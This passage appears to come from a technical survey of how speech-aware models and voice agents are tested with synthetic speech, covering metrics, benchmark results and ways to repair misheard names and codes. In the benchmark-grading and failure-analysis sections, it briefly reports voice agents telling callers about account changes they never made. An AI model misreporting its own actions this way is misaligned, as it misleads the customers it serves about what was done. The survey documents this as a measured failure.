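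The test should also use new voices. Research on training recognizers suggests that variety matters more than sound quality. In *Spoken Language Corpora Augmentation with Domain-Specific Voice-Cloned Speech* (2024), Czyżnikiewicz, Bondaruk and colleagues added 300 hours of synthetic commands to a recognizer's training data. With 11 conventional voices, its WER on SLURP's recordings fell from 74.9% to 68.8%. With 752 cloned voices it fell to 62.6%, although the cloned speech was less intelligible. No one has tested whether an NLU model would benefit in the same way. It might not, because unintelligible speech could fill its training data with errors that no user would cause.

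A test also needs sentences that differ from the training data. The Leyzer organizers drew test commands from each intent and verb pattern in the grammars, so many of them closely resemble training commands. A stricter split would reserve some sentence patterns and slot values, especially names, for the test.

A team could check its own training by comparing four versions of the NLU model, trained on clean text alone, clean text with random word edits, round trips through the assistant's recognizer, and round trips through an unrelated recognizer. The last three should have the same number of training sentences. The team then tests each model on written commands and on both recognizers' transcripts of people reading those commands aloud. Comparing the round-trip models with the random-edit model shows how much of the gain comes from training on recognition errors in particular. The results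 on the two sets of transcripts show how well the gain carries over from one recognizer to the other, and the results on the written commands show any accuracy lost on clean text.

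## Testing speech-aware language models and voice agents with synthetic speech

To test a speech-aware language model, a team gives it the same request twice, once typed and once read aloud by a synthesizer, and compares the two answers. The team compares answers because the model may never produce a transcript, and without one they can't count wrong words or score only the commands whose text changed.

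A wrong answer to the spoken version has more possible causes than a changed transcript, because the model may have misheard a word, or may have heard every word but reasoned less well from audio than from text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested four speech-aware models on two benchmarks and found that all four were less accurate on spoken questions than on typed ones. The gap also appears when models call software tools. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted written tool-calling tests to speech and kept the original labels. On one of these tests, Confetti, the gap was 1.8 points for Qwen3-Omni and 4.8 points for GPT-Realtime-1.5. The failures mostly came from misunderstood argument values, the equivalent of slots.

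### C3T: one question in 43 voices

Some of the researchers behind the 2023 round trip adapted it to speech-aware models as the Cross-modal Capabilities Conservation Test (C3T), introduced in *Preservation of Language Understanding Capabilities in Speech-Aware Large Language Models* (Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, 2025). They started with 154,536 written test items for language models and removed those that people were unlikely to say aloud because they were too long or contained too many formulas and symbols. This left 2,470 prompts, all from eleven tasks in BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions.

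A voice-cloning synthesizer then read each prompt in 43 voices. Of these, 29 represent different accents, and 14 cover every combination of seven age ranges and two genders. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right option and none of the others, so the test doesn't need another language model as a judge.

Let $c_{iv}$ be 1 if the model answers prompt $i$ correctly in voice $v$ and 0 otherwise, and let $t_i$ be the same for the typed prompt. With $N$ prompts and $V$ voices, the two main scores are

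$$\text{fairness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_{i1} = \dots = c_{iV}], \qquad \text{robustness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_{i1} = \dots = c_{iV} = t_i].$$

Fairness is the share of prompts that give the same result in every voice. Robustness is the share that also give that result when typed, so it can never exceed fairness. Accent, age and gender each have a separate fairness score.

| Model | Typed accuracy (%) | Spoken accuracy (%) | Fairness | Robustness |
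|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 21.2 | 7.7 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.4 | 6.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Voxtral Mini | 14.6 | 10.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ultravox | 33.8 | 22.2 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower with spoken input than with typed input. Scores with typed input are also low, perhaps partly because an answer counts as wrong if it discusses the other options before choosing the right one.

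### When a fair model is mostly wrong

Audio Flamingo 3 has the highest fairness, 0.83, although it answered only 8% of the spoken prompts correctly. It got most prompts wrong in every voice, which counts as fair under the formula. $R_{123}$ has the same weakness when an NLU model repeats a mistake, but here it affects most of the test set.

Kubis and colleagues therefore also calculate fairness on only the prompts that a model answered correctly in at least one voice. On these, Audio Flamingo 3 scores 0.002 and Ultravox has the best result, 0.016. Multiplying the published shares by 2,470 gives the underlying counts:

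| Model | Correct in at least one voice | Correct in all 43 voices | Correct when typed | Correct when typed, wrong in all 43 voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 424 | 1 | 523 | 321 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 870 | 8 | 330 | 124 |
| Voxtral Mini | 1,283 | 0 | 360 | 8 |
| Ultravox | 1,437 | 23 | 834 | 11 |

The last two columns best show how much the models lose when prompts are spoken. Audio Flamingo 3, which has the highest fairness, loses the most by this measure. It failed in every voice on 61% of the prompts that it could answer in writing, while Ultravox did so on only 1%.

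A low score on the stricter fairness measure may reflect general unreliability rather than unequal treatment of speakers, because a model must answer correctly for all 43 voices. If a model answered each recording correctly with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it would get all 43 right on only 11% of prompts ($0.95^{43} \approx 0.11$). C3T also has only one recording per voice and prompt, so differences between voices cannot be separated from the variation between renderings described earlier.

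### Synthetic callers with a goal

Voice agents hold a whole conversation and use software tools to look up records or change them. Testing one with a fixed list of spoken commands would leave out its follow-up questions, so researchers use a synthetic caller that can answer them. A typical test call works like this:

1. The test software fills a database with customer records and gives the caller a private goal, such as moving a flight, along with the facts a customer would know.
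2. A language model writes the caller's next line, a synthesizer reads it aloud, and software may add noise or telephone distortion.
3. The agent replies in speech and calls tools that read or change the database.
4. At the end, the test checks whether the agent made the right changes.

Four benchmarks from 2026 follow this pattern. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapted an existing text benchmark to compare spoken with typed conversations. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) compared cascades with models that take audio directly. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open-source products on calls to a bank. Its sequel, *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), introduced VAmoS Energy, a harder test on utility bills.

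| | τ-Voice | EVA-Bench | VAmoS Bench | VAmoS Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 278: retail, airline, telecom | 213: airline, healthcare HR, IT support | 100: credit cards | 100: utility bills, two to four requests each |
| Agents | 3 direct audio models | 7 cascades, 2 hybrids, 3 direct audio models | 7 cascades, 4 direct audio models | 8 cascades, 6 direct audio models |
| Conditions | clean; or accents, noise and interruptions | clean; French accent; café noise; both | various accents and speaking styles | quiet, street, café or television; calm or angry caller |
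| Tasks completed (%) | 31–51 clean, 26–38 realistic | 34–74 clean | 43–71 | 17–45 |

The hybrids in EVA-Bench take audio as input but use a separate synthesizer for their replies. Completion rates aren't comparable across benchmarks because the tasks and definitions of success differ. τ-Voice and EVA-Bench compare the final database with the correct one, and τ-Voice also checks that the agent gave the caller any required information. In both VAmoS tests, a language model judges the conversation together with the tool calls, so an agent can fail for announcing a change it never made or for revealing account details before verifying the caller.

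Ray and colleagues compare the voice agents they tested with GPT-5, which completed 85% of the tasks in text. The best voice agent completed 51% on clean audio, but GPT-4.1, a text model without extended reasoning, completed only 54%. Much of the difference between 85% and 51% may therefore come from the language models and not from speech. The drop from clean to realistic audio is a better-controlled comparison because the agent stays the same. It was 5 points for Google's agent and 12 to 14 points for xAI's and OpenAI's.

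The effect of each condition varied by product. In the retail tasks, accents alone lowered completion by 18 points for xAI's agent and by 1 point for Google's. In VAmoS Energy, pooled completion was 38.7% in quiet conditions, 41.4% with street noise and 8.6% with a television in the background, which some agents answered as if it were the caller.

Results also vary between repeats of the same task, so one test call per task is weak evidence of which tasks an agent can do reliably. GPT-Realtime-1.5 met EVA-Bench's accuracy standard, which combines task completion with truthful and correctly spoken replies, in 47% of trials. It succeeded at least once in five trials on 71% of the scenarios, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all five was 28%.

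### Misheard names and codes

An agent usually has to verify the caller before it can open an account, so a misheard name or code can block the rest of the call. Ray and colleagues identify this as the main bottleneck in the failed calls they examined. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter.

Logic errors were slightly more frequent than mishearing, however. Two people classified 91 failed calls, 43 on tasks that text models had completed and 48 on tasks that most of the voice agents had completed with clean audio. They attributed 77 of the failures to the agent. Of these, 29 were logic errors, 26 were transcription errors and 12 were hallucinations, such as telling the caller about an address change that the agent never made. The other ten were timeouts or missing responses.

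In EVA-Bench, the share of key details that the recognizer transcribed correctly correlated strongly with task completion across seven cascades ($r = 0.93$). Cascades that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of their tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. But better transcription alone can't explain the whole pattern, because the cascades also used different language models. Of two that shared the Nova-3 recognizer, the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of the tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

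VAmoS Energy would have recorded more failures of this kind if its verification tool had required exact spelling. The tool used Soundex, which compares names by their first letter and a rough code for the remaining consonants. It accepted many sound-alike names, though not "Kamila" for "Camila". Of the 1,141 successful calls before exclusions, 336 (29%) depended on this lenient match and would have failed at a company whose software compares names letter by letter.

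### Separating the agent's faults from the test's

A synthetic caller can leave out a request, give a wrong number or hang up too early. The synthesizer can also mispronounce a booking code. These errors are false alarms if the test counts them as failures by the agent.

Bogavelli and colleagues check each call before they score it. A language model checks whether the caller kept to its goal, and an audio model checks whether the caller's speech conveyed the intended content, including key details such as codes. If a call fails either check, the software discards it and runs it again. In a sample of four systems, this happened in 12% of trials. Faulty speech caused less than 4% of the reruns, which is under half a percent of all trials. Nearly all the rest happened because the caller strayed from its instructions.

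This suggests that mispronunciation is a small problem with a good modern synthesizer, but the audio model may miss some errors. The check also doesn't show whether real callers would be equally easy to understand. Testing that requires a comparison with recorded speech, like the one described earlier.

In VAmoS Energy, Meyer and colleagues excluded 402 of 4,200 calls afterwards as faulty. They excluded 305 because the caller had strayed, 60 because the grading was wrong and 37 because the platform lost the session. The excluded calls included 36 successes, since a caller that skips a request can make the task easier. Ray and colleagues checked only failures, so they couldn't find undeserved successes like these.

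Removing calls can also change the results. Excluding 85 of the 300 calls to one product, Vapi, because of the caller raised its completion rate from 14.7% to 20.5%. In most of these calls, the caller hung up when the agent used filler phrases while running a tool, despite instructions to wait. Real customers might hang up for the same reason, so it's debatable whether these failures were entirely due to the test.

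A synthetic caller's report of success is also unreliable. In VAmoS Energy, callers reported meeting their goal in 2,072 calls, but 54% of those calls failed the check. A caller told "your payment is recorded" can't tell whether the agent recorded the right amount.

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids faulty audio by testing without audio. It tests only the language model in a cascade, giving it text that resembles a speech recognizer's output. The test software can drop, repeat or replace chosen words, or split one sentence into several messages, as happens when a system mistakes a pause for the end of a turn. It stores both the intended and the altered text, so if the altered text contains a wrong tracking number, the record shows that the test introduced the error and that the language model is responsible only for how it responds.

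Simulated backend tools return different results for right and wrong arguments. Six of the seven models that Mishra and colleagues tested earned 82% to 89% of the available points for choosing the right tool, but 65% to 78% for argument values. This gap resembles the one between intents and slots, even though most of these conversations contained no simulated recognition errors.

Only 53 of the 490 scenarios include such damage, and 43 of these contain split sentences rather than wrong words. The benchmark therefore mainly tests how language models conduct phone calls and reveals little about their robustness to recognition errors. A team could extend it by inserting errors from its own round trips, especially in names and numbers.

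### Cascades and direct audio models

Comparisons between finished products don't show a consistent advantage for either design. In EVA-Bench, the cascades completed 51% of the tasks on average and the direct audio models 52%. The best cascade completed 73.6% and the best direct audio model 73.9%. But accented speech and background noise affected the cascades more. Their completion rate fell by an average of 10 points with a French accent and 19 points when Bogavelli and colleagues added café noise as well. None of the three direct audio models became significantly less accurate with the accent, and their average fell by no more than 5 points with both the accent and the noise.

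The two VAmoS tests disagree about the order. On the bank calls, the best cascade completed 71% of the tasks and the best direct audio model 67%. On the utility calls, the top four agents were all direct audio models. Six systems took part in both tests with the same main models:

| | Bank calls (%) | Utility calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipecat, cascade | 71.0 | 17.3 |
| LiveKit, cascade | 70.3 | 29.4 |
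| Vapi, cascade | 69.3 | 20.5 |
| ElevenLabs, cascade | 67.3 | 36.4 |
| OpenAI Realtime, direct audio | 67.0 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, direct audio | 62.3 | 25.6 |

OpenAI Realtime overtook three of the four cascades, but ElevenLabs stayed slightly ahead of it. The second test had longer calls, more tools and background noise, so the change in order could be due to any of these. Another possible cause is that GPT-4.1 mini, the language model in all four cascades, is too weak to handle several requests in a row. Six cascades with that model completed between 17% and 36% of the utility calls, so the recognizer, the synthesizer and the software that connects them also matter a great deal.

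To isolate the effect of audio input, researchers have to compare systems built on the same language model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* did this with synthetic speech from six voices, pairing each open speech-aware model with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and the same underlying language model. When Ultravox and its matched cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so those errors came from the language model rather than the recognizer.

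Choi and colleagues also gave the SLURP recordings to Qwen2.5-Omni, a direct audio model from the same family as the text model in their cascade, after fine-tuning it on the same written commands. These are the results for the 7B versions:

| Background chatter | Intents, cascade (%) | Intents, direct audio (%) | Slot F1, cascade (%) | Slot F1, direct audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 82.0 | 86.0 | 59.8 | 65.1 |
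| 5 dB | 50.7 | 59.5 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| 0 dB | 26.1 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 22.4 |

The direct audio model did better on both measures, but its advantage on slots was less dependable. With the 3B versions, its lead in slot F1 was under 2 points without added noise and disappeared at 5 dB. In one example, the smaller model recognized a request for music but returned "rock" when the user had said "rap". The cascade copied the correct word from its transcript. A model that generates slot values directly from audio can therefore substitute a plausible but wrong word, with no transcript to check.

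The two studies disagree about noise. At 0 dB, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that a strong cascade lost at most 4.2 points on its text-based tasks, while the direct audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them. Choi and colleagues found the opposite ranking at the same noise level, with chatter from the same collection. Differences in the speech may explain part of the disagreement. SLURP's commands are short, and its recordings have room echo and distant speakers even before noise is added, whereas clean synthetic speech is easier for Whisper to transcribe. The studies also used different direct audio models, and only Choi and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for the task. A team choosing between the two designs should test both on its own commands in realistic noise, with recorded speech if possible.

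### Whether asking again recovers lost details

An agent that suspects an error can read a value back or ask the caller to repeat or spell it. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) measures how well this works in 200 short calls in which an agent collects details such as names, codes, email addresses and dates. Most calls involve only one value. The simulated caller is unusually helpful, because it spells accurately when asked and corrects every mistake the agent reads back. When the conversations were in text, an agent completed all 200 tasks.

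In speech, the agents' first version of the value was often wrong, from 42% of the time for Grok to 69% for GPT-Realtime-2 with its highest reasoning setting. What happened next depended on the repair:

| Repair after a wrong first value | Final value correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Reading it back | 26 |
| Asking for the spelling | 24 |
| Both | 35 |

Even with both steps, about two thirds of the wrong values stayed wrong. Agents often repeated the original error or invented a replacement. The agents decided when to check and checked difficult values more often, so these figures may understate how much the repairs help.

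A second version of the test addresses this with a prompt that tells the agent to ask for the value, have it spelled or read it back, correct it, and get confirmation before saving it. These instructions raised the share of correct results on ordinary calls by 15 to 37 points and added 21 to 28 seconds per call. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all three conditions (regular, noisy, and with interruptions) rose by 14 to 31 points, but only to between 37% and 54%.

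Spelling a word out often fails because the letters pass through the same audio channel and speech model as the original word. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a user who spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O", and the system wrote "Zoe". Many of the cascades in EVA-Bench didn't respond to short or spelled-out replies.

Transcripts can be easier to repair when the speaker has to repeat only some of the words. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) trained a small network to estimate which words a recognizer would get right if the audio were clearer. The system asks the speaker to repeat only those words, naming the words on either side, and a language model inserts the reply without changing the rest of the transcript. On recordings of meetings and dinner parties, this reduced WER by up to 24%. Training requires a clear version of each noisy recording, and synthetic speech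 can be used if no close-microphone recording exists.

The method assumes that the repetition is clearer than the original. It can't fix errors that would occur even in a quiet room, such as confusing words that sound alike. If a recognizer writes "Shivon" for "Siobhan", repeating the name won't correct the spelling, but spelling it aloud might.

Some values can be checked against a database instead. In calls with two or three linked values, Ray and Barres had the software validate each value and let the agent retry before moving on. This raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. Such a check works for an existing customer number but not for a new email address, which the company has no record of.

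A voice agent may correct a mistake only after acting on it. In *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that hears "fifty Oak Street" instead of "fifteen". If it sends the package and then cancels the order when the user objects, the final database is correct even though the assistant acted on the wrong address. They propose recording wrong actions, completed repairs and extra user turns separately, and running every task with both the original and a degraded recording. They also note that adding noise only to the first request makes repair look too easy, because a real user often makes the second attempt from the same noisy room.
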